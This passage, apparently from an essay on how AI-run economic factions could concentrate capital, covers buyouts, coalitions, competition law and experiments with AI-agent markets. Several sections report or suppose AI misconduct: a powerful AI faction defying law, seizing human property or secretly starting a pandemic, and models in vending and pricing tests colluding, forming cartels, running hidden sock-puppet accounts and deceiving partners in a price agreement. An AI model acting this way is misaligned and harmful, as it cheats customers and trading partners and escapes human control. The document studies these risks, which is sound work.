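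Buyers also compete with one another for smaller companies. Blake reports that Anthropic considered buying the start-up Decart for $6 billion but decided against it, and that by October 2026 Amazon was in talks to buy it for about $7 billion. With several rich buyers, a promising start-up can get a good price or stay independent for longer. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, by contrast, a single incumbent has more to lose than anyone else.

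### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, the buyer pays to license a company's technology and hires its most important people, but the company continues to exist. One such deal involved Windsurf, which makes tools for programmers. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. Google then paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the chief executive and part of the research staff. Within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

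Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models. Groq's founder moved to Nvidia, but Groq announced it would continue as an independent company. A company that has lost its founder and given its main competitor a licence may compete much less vigorously, so a count of independent firms can miss this kind of consolidation.

Hiring away a company's workers works even when its owner refuses to sell, because its most valuable assets are often people who are free to leave. AI factions would be less exposed to this, because rivals could not poach loyal AI workers.

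A supplier that serves several rival factions may also lose the others as customers once one of them buys a stake in it, which makes neutral suppliers less attractive to buy. After Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, OpenAI phased out its work with Scale.

### Shares in rivals

Many of the largest AI investments have been minority stakes. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, worth roughly $135 billion. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google owned 14 percent of it, according to court documents from early 2025.

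Such stakes can weaken competition even if they carry no votes. Suppose two firms share the market in the Cournot example, and one owns 14 percent of the other. The owner gets part of its rival's profit, so it cuts its own output slightly, and the price rises from 0.33 above cost to 0.35. With a 27 percent stake, the price rises to 0.37. A full merger would raise it further, to 0.50.

The same stakes also limit how far the owners' fortunes can diverge. If Anthropic outgrew every other developer, Google and Amazon would still own part of it, even if their own models failed.

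Anthropic was able to raise billions of dollars from Google, a competitor, by selling a claim on its future profits without giving Google a say in its decisions. According to the same court documents, Google's stake came with no voting rights and no seat on the board.

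## How rivals and governments respond to a leading faction

Google is willing to own 14 percent of Anthropic without voting rights because it expects courts to protect its claim on the profits. The capital of factions A to E likewise consists of claims that somebody has to enforce. A faction that keeps growing may eventually be able to ignore the enforcer, but its rivals and the government can act before then.

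### From wealth to power

Salib and Goldstein (2026) observe in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a rich faction can buy weapons or political influence. It can also refuse to sell something that others depend on. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a few companies control much of the world's cognitive labour. These companies could paralyse a country, much as a general strike would, by cutting off its access to essential AI systems.

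Wealth alone doesn't give its owner this kind of power, because a government can take the wealth away. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. The government claimed billions in unpaid taxes from his oil company, Yukos, and sold off its assets, most of which ended up with a state-owned competitor. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. Its shareholders received shares in all of them, so the break-up divided control of the business but left its ownership as concentrated as before.

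Both companies were small compared with the states that acted against them. Suppose the government of A to E takes a tenth of everyone's income and spends it all on courts, police and armed forces. If A stops paying, the government has only what the others pay, and A can start to arm itself.

| A's share of all income | Revenue from the others, as a share of all income | Part of A's income that would match it |
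|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 70% | 3% | 4% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |

The other factions can respond by paying higher taxes. While A has 30 percent of total income, a 50 percent tax on B, C, D and E would raise more than A's entire income. Once A has 90 percent, it could match everything the others earn with a ninth of its own income. The table therefore suggests that a government has to act while the leader is still fairly small, though existing weapons, and the loyalty of the people or AI systems that operate them, may matter more than any single year's budget.

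A government that could always overpower the strongest faction might itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Capital could then have many owners as long as that government chose to respect their property. Without such a government, the factions would have to enforce the rules against one another.

### Coalitions against the leader

Beren Millidge thinks rivals would probably join forces against a leading AI. He compares the situation to multiplayer strategy games, where a large empire grows faster because it has more land and people. A human player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually wins easily. Human opponents, however, can see where the lead is heading and unite against the leader, and after alliances shift many times, two blocs of nearly equal strength tend to remain. Similarly, a leading AI might beat any one rival but not several at once. Millidge concludes that an oligopoly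 of AIs is more likely than a single dominant one, unless one AI gains a decisive advantage early.

He admits that coalitions form more easily in games than they have in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas empires communicated slowly and often had other aims. AI factions could talk as fast as players do, but how much they would care about relative power depends on their goals.

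A coalition also has to form in time. Suppose again that A doubles eleven times for every ten times the others double. Starting from 30 percent of the total, A passes half after the others have doubled about twelve times. That gives the others about twelve years to agree on a response if they double once a year, or about one year if they double once a month. If they double once a month and A doubles twice as often, they have about five weeks. Millidge makes an exception for extremely fast growth, and expects coalitions to last longer if returns to scale eventually diminish and the leader slows down.

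Rivals and governments can respond to a lead only if they notice it. Satellites can photograph data centres and factories, but they can't show how good an unreleased model is or who ultimately owns a private company. Salib and Goldstein oppose a broad right to privacy for AI systems partly because an AI could use it to develop new capabilities unseen, and parties that misjudge each other's strength find it harder to compromise and are more likely to fight. Factions that wanted to contain one another would need some form of mutual inspection, which would also expose the secrets they rely on to compete.

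Even a coalition that forms in time may fall apart, because each member bears the full loss from its own contribution but shares the benefit with the others. Suppose E loses 1 by refusing to trade with A, and its refusal is worth 5 to B, C, D and E together. If they benefit in proportion to their capital, E gets a seventh of that, or about 0.7, which is less than it loses, so it would rather keep trading with A. The coalition could pay E to stay, but A could also offer it money to leave.

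A can also offer B an alliance. Together they have 55 percent, enough to outgrow the others. B would hold 45 percent of a bloc with A, compared with 36 percent of a bloc with C, D and E. But A is the larger partner and could exclude B next. If exclusion would leave B with nothing, B should accept only if it thinks A is at least 79 percent likely to keep the alliance.

### The precedent problem

The same danger exists in blocs with many members. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control 1 percent of output. If growth speeds up with size, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If the smallest possible majority breaks away each time, the leading group shrinks to 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2 people, and then to one if either of the last two is slightly stronger. People who foresee this may prefer a world in which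 no group excludes another.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled such foresight in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each party in their model has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the power in the current coalition can expel the rest for good, and no promise is binding. Every party wants above all to be in the final coalition. It also wants that coalition to have as little total power as possible, because members share the gains in proportion to their power.

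Suppose that all parties have nearly, but never exactly, equal power. A coalition of two is unstable because the stronger member expels the weaker. A coalition of three is stable. Any two members could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it knows it would be expelled next. In a coalition of four, five or six, three members can together hold more than half of the power, so they expel the rest and form a stable coalition of three.

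Seven members are stable again. Three of them have less than half of the power, and a group of four, five or six would go on to shrink to three, so those who would lose their places don't cooperate. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one:

1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, …

With 100 parties, the final coalition has 63 members. A group of 31 would also be stable, but it is too weak to expel the other 69, and 63 is the next stable size. The group of 51 in Forethought's example would not form, because 31 of its members could later expel the other 20. In this model, foresight therefore stops the process after one round, with 37 parties expelled and 63 left instead of one.

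The 37 strongest parties lose because the others want a coalition with as little total power as possible. Something similar happens to A when the model is applied to the five factions. Three groups have 55 percent of the power, the smallest majority available.

| Group | Power of each member | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30, 25 | A expels B |
| A, D and E | 30, 15, 10 | A expels D and E |
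| B, C and E | 25, 20, 10 | Nobody can safely expel anyone |

B, C and E therefore exclude A and D. C and E could then expel B, but E refuses because C would expel E next. B gets 45 percent of this coalition, as much as it would get in an alliance with A, and it doesn't have to trust anyone.

But stable coalitions are fragile. If one of the 63 parties disappears, 31 of the remaining 62 can expel the other 31. If E sells its capital to B, B has 35 of the coalition's 55 and can expel C. Each member therefore has a strong reason to stop the others from merging, even if it makes no offer of its own.

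Requiring more power to expel a party can also make expulsion more likely. If expulsion required 60 percent of the power, neither of two nearly equal parties could expel the other. Two such parties in a group of three could therefore expel the third without having to fear each other.

The model only partly fits economic competition, because its losers disappear, whereas A and D would keep their property, trade with each other and continue to grow. In Forethought's growth equation, the combined share of B, C and E would rise from 55 percent to only 69 percent by time 1.5. During that time, A and D could offer E better terms or develop their own technology.

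The model's result also depends on the parties knowing who will be expelled next. Suppose the 51 people in Forethought's example can't predict this, and chance decides who survives each later round. Each then has a 1 in 51 chance of ending up with everything, or about 2 percent, compared with a guaranteed 1 percent share if nobody excludes anyone. A faction that considers twice as much influence twice as valuable should take that gamble, even over a secure place among the 63, which is worth 1.6 percent. So fear of the precedent deters only those who want security or can tell they would be among the next expelled.

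Forethought gives several reasons why a bloc might exclude others despite the precedent that sets. Binding commitments and shared ideology could hold the bloc together, as they could a buyout. Some people also accept such risks, as when groups stage coups even though each coup makes the next one easier to imagine. And if a single country outgrows the rest of the world, its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

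The last reason applies especially well to an AI faction staffed by loyal copies. If such a faction alone holds more than half of all capital, it has no members who might exclude one another, so the precedent does not threaten it. Coalitions are therefore most useful before any single faction reaches that size.

### Why AI factions might keep the law

Fear of becoming the next target could also discourage theft. *The case for AI property rights* (2026) argues that if a group of AIs seized human property, each of them would have to wonder whether it was next, and everyone would invest less. The essay compares this to the other 49 US states seizing Alaska's non-federal wealth, which is about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution, take all of it and easily win a civil war. According to the essay, they don't do this mainly because it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

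The Alaska example somewhat understates the incentive to seize wealth, because Alaska has less than a hundredth of America's wealth. A faction that could seize 70 percent of the world's capital would have far more to gain, and might not need anyone's trust afterwards.

This fear also protects the leader. If B, C, D and E confiscate A's factories merely because A is the largest, B becomes the largest and has reason to worry that it will be next. A general rule, such as one barring any faction from owning more than 40 percent of all capital, would alarm B less because B can see that it is still far from the limit.

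Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems with the right to own property, make contracts and sue would have good reason to keep the peace with humans. The same arithmetic applies to AI factions. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the original resources from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more.

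If faction A owns only 30 percent of all resources but has an even chance of defeating all the others, war is worth more to A than its property. The others would have to give A another 10 percent of all resources to make it indifferent between war and peace. Law can therefore protect a division of property more easily when that division roughly matches what each side could win by force.

Trade widens the range of divisions of wealth that can last. Suppose peaceful trade would eventually triple everyone's wealth, while the winner of a war would have nobody to trade with and would stop growing. A would then expect 90 from peace and 40 from war, so it would obey the law. If A were certain to win without destroying anything, it would get 100 from war and would attack.

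Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar case using an AI that wants only to produce paperclips. If the AI is about as capable as a human, theft is a bad strategy, because prison or deactivation would end its production. If it can own property, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett allows that this might not work for every AI, since some might want to steal for its own sake, but expects such goals to be rare.

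Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that an AI would look for profitable crimes whatever the law prohibited. He said it might secretly start a pandemic if it expected to benefit and was unlikely to be caught. Byrnes thinks people underestimate how much the economy depends on most humans not even considering such plans.

The more a faction owns, the higher its chance of success must be for a crime to be worth the risk. Suppose a successful crime would give the faction all capital and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The faction then gains on average only if its chance of success is greater than its current share of capital. That share is 10 percent for E and 30 percent for A, and a faction with 90 percent would need a chance above 90 percent. Wealth therefore gives a faction more to lose, as Barnett's argument implies, but it may also raise the chance of success,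 because a rich faction is harder to investigate and punish.

### When the leader no longer needs the law

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails for a sufficiently powerful AI. Such an AI could win a war while losing almost nothing, before its opponents could fight back or destroy what it wanted. It would also have nothing to gain from trade. They think only an extremely powerful AI would be in this position, because comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile even with a partner who is worse at everything.

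Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant who charges $300, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need AI chips to live. But if the AI is short of energy, which humans do need, it may do better to take the energy for itself.

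Comparative advantage protects rival AI factions less than it protects humans. A rival's AI workers run on the same chips and electricity as the leader's. If the leader's models are better at every task, the leader could produce more by running them on the rival's chips than by hiring the rival. The rival would then be useful to the leader mainly for knowledge or tools that the leader couldn't copy.

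A rival could make conquest unprofitable for the leading faction by preparing to destroy its own data centres if attacked. This threat would work even if the leading faction had no interest in trade, provided that it wanted the rival's chips and couldn't disable the destruction system first. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might build a similar defence, an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked them.

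Strong factions might also respect one another's property but not that of the weak. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that people don't regard a farmer who takes eggs from a hen as a thief. Two AIs could similarly agree not to rob each other while dividing up everything that humans own. They might be able to inspect each other's minds to check that the agreement would hold.

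Factions could divide into large owners against small ones, but small factions may be safe for as long as they help keep larger ones in balance. In the coalition of B, C and E, for example, C has a good reason to protect E, because B would be stronger than C if E disappeared. Humans would have the same protection only if their support could affect the outcome.

*The case for AI property rights* argues that large differences in ability rarely lead to theft under a shared legal system. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize the seller's stock. The worst expropriations mostly happened when societies with separate legal systems met, as in nineteenth-century Tasmania. The essay therefore concludes that property would be much safer if AIs enter the economy gradually and in many mixed organisations.

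The essay also accepts that its argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, since there would then be no other powerful AI to learn from its behaviour. It puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 percent. That estimate dates from January 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and would probably be higher today.

### Competition law in 2025 and 2026

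Competition law comes closest to a general limit on a leading faction, but it doesn't prohibit size. In the United States, a company may have a monopoly if it got there by making a better product. It may not gain or keep that monopoly by buying or shutting out its competitors. A faction could therefore legally outgrow all its rivals. Courts also assess monopoly power one market at a time, so a faction with 30 percent of every market might never count as a monopolist.

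The most important recent cases concern businesses that existed before the current AI boom. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search by paying other companies to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 the same judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. But he banned exclusive contracts, including those for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

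An order to share data makes diffusion a legal duty. In terms of RAND's two-bloc model, it closes the technology gap faster without taking any property from the leader. But it can do little if the leader's advantage comes from chips or factories that competitors can't copy.

In a separate case, another judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September for similar conduct.

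In November 2025, Meta defeated the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) attempt to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The judge ruled that Meta no longer had a monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Competitors had changed the market faster than the law could, but only because TikTok could enter it and raise enough capital to grow.

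Regulators have done less about AI developers themselves. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp and whether Google was unfairly using publishers' material for its AI services. Two months later, the Commission approved Google's purchase of the security company Wiz without conditions.

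Slowness is a serious problem for this kind of enforcement. Almost five years passed between the US government's lawsuit over Google's search business and the judge's decision on remedies. An economy that doubled every year would grow about thirtyfold in that time. AI could help courts and regulators work faster, but it would also help the defendant produce more arguments and appeals. Temporary orders are quicker. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its WhatsApp rule before finishing its investigation.

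Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool against the concentration of economic and political power. Salib and Goldstein propose rules that deal with power more directly. The rules would bar AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and would require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

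Such rules would also suit a world of rival factions, since they could stop a leader from turning its wealth into force while leaving its trade unrestricted. But a regulator would have to recognise which investments were investments in power. A faction could describe a factory that makes delivery drones as an ordinary business and later use it to make weapons.

### Factions that operate across borders

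A government can seize only property within its reach, so a faction with property in many countries may decide to leave one of them. European competition law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Suppose faction A has annual revenue of 100, including 20 from Europe, where it makes a profit of 6. A might pay the maximum fine of 10 once to stay in the market. If it expected that fine every year, it would lose 4 a year by staying, so it would do better to leave unless Europe could seize factories or data centres worth more than leaving would save.

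Governments have more influence when they act together. If the countries that supply 80 of A's revenue jointly threaten to exclude it, A risks losing a profit of 24 a year, compared with 6 when one government acts alone. But each government may hope to attract A's factories and jobs by staying out of the agreement. E faces much the same problem when deciding whether to stop trading with A.

A leading faction's home government may also protect it. After the European Commission fined Google in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Such threats can turn a dispute with one company into a dispute between states, though enforcement remains possible.

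A leading faction's threat to leave a country is weak if customers there can easily replace what it sells. A country that lost access to the best AI model could use an open one that is four to seven months older. But it might be unable to replace the AI systems that run its hospitals, power grid and army, even with a slightly worse model available for free, because it would have to rebuild and test everything that depends on them. In that case, the government would have more to fear from a withdrawal than the faction would.

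### Governments that depend on the leader

Forethought expects a company trying to outgrow the world to lobby the government, warn that interference would damage the economy, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make officials rely on its services. If its factories and robots were doubling quickly, the company might need to delay intervention by only a few months.

Competition between states could have the same effect. In Carvalho's scenario, governments are desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind, so they give AI companies a separate set of rules. This helps the companies take over other industries, such as energy and logistics. The companies then become partnerships with the state for security reasons, and the officials who should restrain them come to depend on their success.

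A government can avoid depending on a leading private faction by taking control of it. Carvalho notes that governments nationalised or directed factories during major wars, when industrial production became essential to national security. AI may be essential in peacetime too, so this control could last much longer. If a government took over A, it would own 30 percent of all capital and also decide disputes about the other 70 percent. B, C, D and E would have to rely on elections, independent courts or other governments to protect what they own.

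## Experiments with economies of AI agents

The arguments so far rely mostly on equations, the history of human companies, and teams of AI agents that work for one employer. Researchers have also built small economies in which AI agents earn money separately and compete for customers. Some of these economies became concentrated and others did not, and comparing them helps identify the causes of concentration.

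### One agent with many jobs

A human worker can do only a few jobs at once, so even the best plumber in a city leaves work for the others, but the owner of an AI agent can run a thousand copies of it. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) examine how this affects competition using AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform from December 2025. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill. The platform favours agents with low prices and a good reputation for the type of task. A setting called capacity limits how many jobs an agent can hold at once.

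The tests of concentration used agents that acted at random, without language models. Raising each agent's capacity from one job to eight made incomes much more unequal when there were few types of task, because agents with good reputations could accept nearly every job they were able to win. The effect was much weaker with many types of task, because a reputation in one skill didn't help in another. In a market of 100 agents, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of task to 0.24 with 64.

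Good work raised an agent's reputation, which brought it more work, and a high capacity let it take all of that work. The agents had no strategy, so clever strategy cannot explain this result. Chiu and colleagues write that a single agent can dominate a market with one type of task, but a Gini coefficient of 0.70 is well short of that. One agent doing all the work would give 0.99, while 30 agents sharing it equally would give 0.70.

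Eight language models then competed against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, earned 15 percent of all income on average, and GPT-5 earned 14 percent. The average shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,160, compared with 1,000 for ten equal agents. But each agent could hold only three jobs, and the platform listed about 13 per round, so no agent could do more than about a quarter of the work. Averaging over ten runs also hides some of the concentration within each run.

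Other rules helped losers catch up. An agent that bid but won nothing got free training, and evidence about past work lost half its weight every round. Skill also had a cap, so a leader eventually could not improve further.

AI-Work leaves out the cost of computing, which would limit how many copies of its agents a real faction could run. If one faction had the best agent for every task but only 30 percent of the chips, most of the work would still go to other factions' agents, unless those factions rented out their chips to it.

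Agents can also win work through better instructions. GPT-5 agents prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead each took 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for GPT-5 agents with an ordinary prompt. Rivals could copy such a prompt in minutes if they saw it, so a better prompt seems a poor basis for a lasting lead.

Before AI-Work, *CompeteAI* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) put language models in charge of restaurants that competed for simulated customers. Chiu and colleagues cite it for the same winner-take-all pattern they found in markets with one type of task.

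### Buyers who choose alike

Sellers can also become dominant because AI buyers all make the same choice. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents chose freight carriers. In every experiment, they crowded onto a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a track record, because they all had the same preferences. That carrier ran out of space, so within days the excess demand spread to others, including newcomers without ratings.

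Showing each agent more carriers raised average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43 on the study's scale. Concentration fell by 0.15 when the agents were told how much space each carrier had. A carrier with a fixed number of lorries has to turn customers away once they are full, but a supplier of AI workers can keep accepting customers until it runs out of chips. Limited capacity would therefore take longer to help smaller AI suppliers than it took to help the smaller carriers.

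Speed can matter more than quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that every AI buyer it tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. In one of the least biased cases, GPT-4.1 was looking for a contractor and still took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A faction with more computing power could therefore win trade just by answering sooner. Buyers could remove much of this advantage by waiting for several offers and comparing them in random order.

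Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much a stronger model helps in negotiations over real goods. Sixty-nine employees each gave a Claude agent $100 to spend and a list of belongings to sell, and the agents traded without human help. The company ran four versions of the market. In two, it randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

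In the market whose deals the employees carried out, all the agents used Opus and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These gains were 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. If a faction had the same advantage and its yearly trade equalled half its capital, it would gain about 6 percent of its capital a year.

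Participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Someone who doesn't notice a loss has little reason to pay for a better agent, so an advantage in negotiation could last even when the better model is available for everyone to buy. AI factions would presumably check their trades more carefully than office workers selling used goods. Participants also could not use their gains to buy a better agent, so the experiment cannot show whether such an advantage compounds.

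### Price wars

Firms run by AI can also drive one another out of business. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five such firms sold the same product to 50 simulated customers for 365 days. Each firm began with 500 in cash and paid 1 for every unit of stock and 2 a day in overheads. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash left the market permanently.

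| Model that ran the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

Firms run by Gemini and GPT undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and the survivors then raised their prices. Each model was run three times. Across Gemini's three runs, 13 of 15 firms (87 percent) failed. Only two firms survived, so at least one of the three markets must have lost every seller.

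Sonnet's firms faced the same costs and customers as the firms in the other runs, so the market had room for five firms. The monopolies in the other runs came from bad pricing, not from the high fixed costs that create a natural monopoly. A survivor could charge more than three times its costs only because no new firm could enter. In an open market, such a price would attract competitors, as U.S. Steel's high prices helped Bethlehem Steel.

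Bankruptcies became more common when customers compared more prices. When customers could see all five firms' prices, more than 65 percent of firms failed with every model, even if all five had instructions to keep their prices above unit cost. AI buyers that can easily compare prices could therefore reduce the number of sellers. The five firms started with the same cash, whereas A could bear the same daily loss for three times as long as E, so the winner of a price war between A and E would be easier to predict.

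*Agent Bazaar* includes a second market, for used cars, in which one dishonest seller secretly runs several accounts. When that seller controlled nine of the twelve accounts, an observer would have counted twelve competitors although there were only four. Buyers grew suspicious, and the nine accounts earned only 10 to 17 percent of revenue. But buyers also made about 40 percent fewer bids than when the dishonest seller had three accounts. AI makes false identities easy to maintain, which is another reason to measure consolidation by who controls capital rather than by the number of apparent competitors.

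### A town run by agents

Customers in these markets bring money from outside, so the tests cannot show what happens to money after a firm earns it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated lakeside district in Nepal with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could change prices and wages. The paper analyses 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

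Money mostly stayed with whoever received it first. When tourist arrivals rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold but wages only 3 percent, which could have been due to chance. Owners changed about 0.3 percent of their menu prices. Twenty randomly chosen agents who each received an extra 5,000 rupees still held 97 percent of the money after 13 days. People typically spend 20 to 50 percent of such a windfall.

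After two weeks, agents' wealth ranks had barely changed. In longer runs, they changed considerably.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Correlation between first and last wealth ranks | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 51% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that no agent changed rank. Wealth became slightly less concentrated over time, although the last row comes from a single run.

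The town's result is weak evidence against the models in which the thriftiest owner ends up with all the capital, because savings earn a return in those models. The town's agents saved almost everything, but their bank balances earned no interest, so even the thriftiest agent could not pull ahead by saving.

The choice of language model affected every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. Replacing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini coefficient by 6 percent and the share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking by 62 percent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. *Agent Bazaar* also produced either monopolies or five stable firms depending on the model, so these numbers are not a safe guide to how newer models would behave.

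### Who decides who works

An agent can also get ahead by controlling others' access to work. In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang ran 24 separate worlds, each with six identical agents and lasting up to 25 days. Every agent used 3 units of energy a day, plus a little for each call to its language model, and dropped out when it ran out. Agents could gain energy only by solving cybersecurity tasks, of which there were three a day.

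In six of the worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks. In six others, they held the same elections, but the leader had no power and a computer assigned the tasks at random. Giving the leader real power raised inequality by 0.085, measured as the average of the Gini coefficients for tasks received and energy held. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but they left tasks unassigned on fewer days.

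Most of the increase in inequality came from energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.15, compared with 0.02 for tasks. But these economies were shrinking. The agents in the twelve worlds solved 62 tasks in total, about five per world, and the average agent lasted 11 days. An agent that had dropped out counted as holding zero, so the measure partly reflects which agents ran out first. Factions in a fast-growing economy would have ways to earn a living other than asking the leader for work.

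The agents also lent each other energy and traded votes for tasks. In four other worlds, where energy did not affect survival, transfers fell from 41 to 1, but the agents still competed over who would assign the work. Abundance might therefore end some dealings between factions without ending their competition for control.

### Separate owners who act as one

Unlike price wars and buyouts, collusion doesn't reduce the number of sellers or owners, but the sellers set prices or divide customers much as a single company would. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which AI systems reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. The language-model agents in that work kept prices high in a repeated pricing game.

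Earlier, simpler programs had also colluded. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the research back to automated pricing on early online markets, and cites experiments in which independent learning programs settled on high prices without communicating. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Han and colleagues in which firms run by GPT-4 gradually raised their prices above competitive levels, and came close to forming a full cartel once they could communicate. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents that sold several goods divided the markets among themselves without being told to.

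In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested language models in markets where firms choose how much to produce. Prices sometimes reached twice the level expected if each firm maximized its own profit independently. In markets with several firms, the large and medium-sized ones held back production, while small ones sometimes produced more than the competitive amount. The models chose well when they faced rivals with fixed or purely self-interested strategies, so the high prices probably weren't just mistakes.

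If A, B, C, D and E fixed prices in this way, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of their capital would stay at 2,250, because no capital would have changed hands. Each would still choose its own investments and could leave the cartel at any time. Customers would face something like a monopoly, but no faction could give orders to another. A cartel of all five would have few outsiders to overcharge, so its profits would have to come from people and from factions too small to join.

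### What breaks a cartel

A cartel's high price gives every member a reason to cheat by selling more. Suppose n identical firms share the Cournot market described earlier, with no fixed costs. Each earns N per round if they compete and C if they divide a monopoly's output equally. A firm that cheats earns D for one round, after which the others notice and compete forever. Cheating doesn't pay if

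δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

where δ is the value that the firm puts on profit in the next round, as a fraction of the same profit now.

| Firms | N, competing | C, colluding | D, cheating once | Lowest δ that sustains the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.75 |

Five factions that could change their output every day and see each other's sales would pass this test easily, since profits lose almost no value over a day. If they took k rounds to notice cheating, δᵏ would have to exceed the figure in the last column. With profits discounted at 30 percent a year and a market of constant size, five firms would have to notice cheating within about 20 months. Secret sales are therefore a bigger threat to such a cartel than impatience.

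*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments used identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, a cartel is harder to keep together when some members are less patient than others, because the impatient ones gain more from cheating. Patience makes factions harder to buy out, which hinders one route to joint control, but it also makes them more reliable members of a cartel, which is another route.

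Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has seen cartels form and break up in its vending-machine tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the basic version, in which one model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models compete and can email, trade with and pay one another.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs with three models. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 always refused. Fable 5 still finished behind both. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

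In a later test, an agreement on prices failed quickly, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle and reselling them. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always chose the cheapest machine, this would nearly triple Sol's profit, because it would earn $0.64 a bottle on every sale instead of $0.65 on a third of them.

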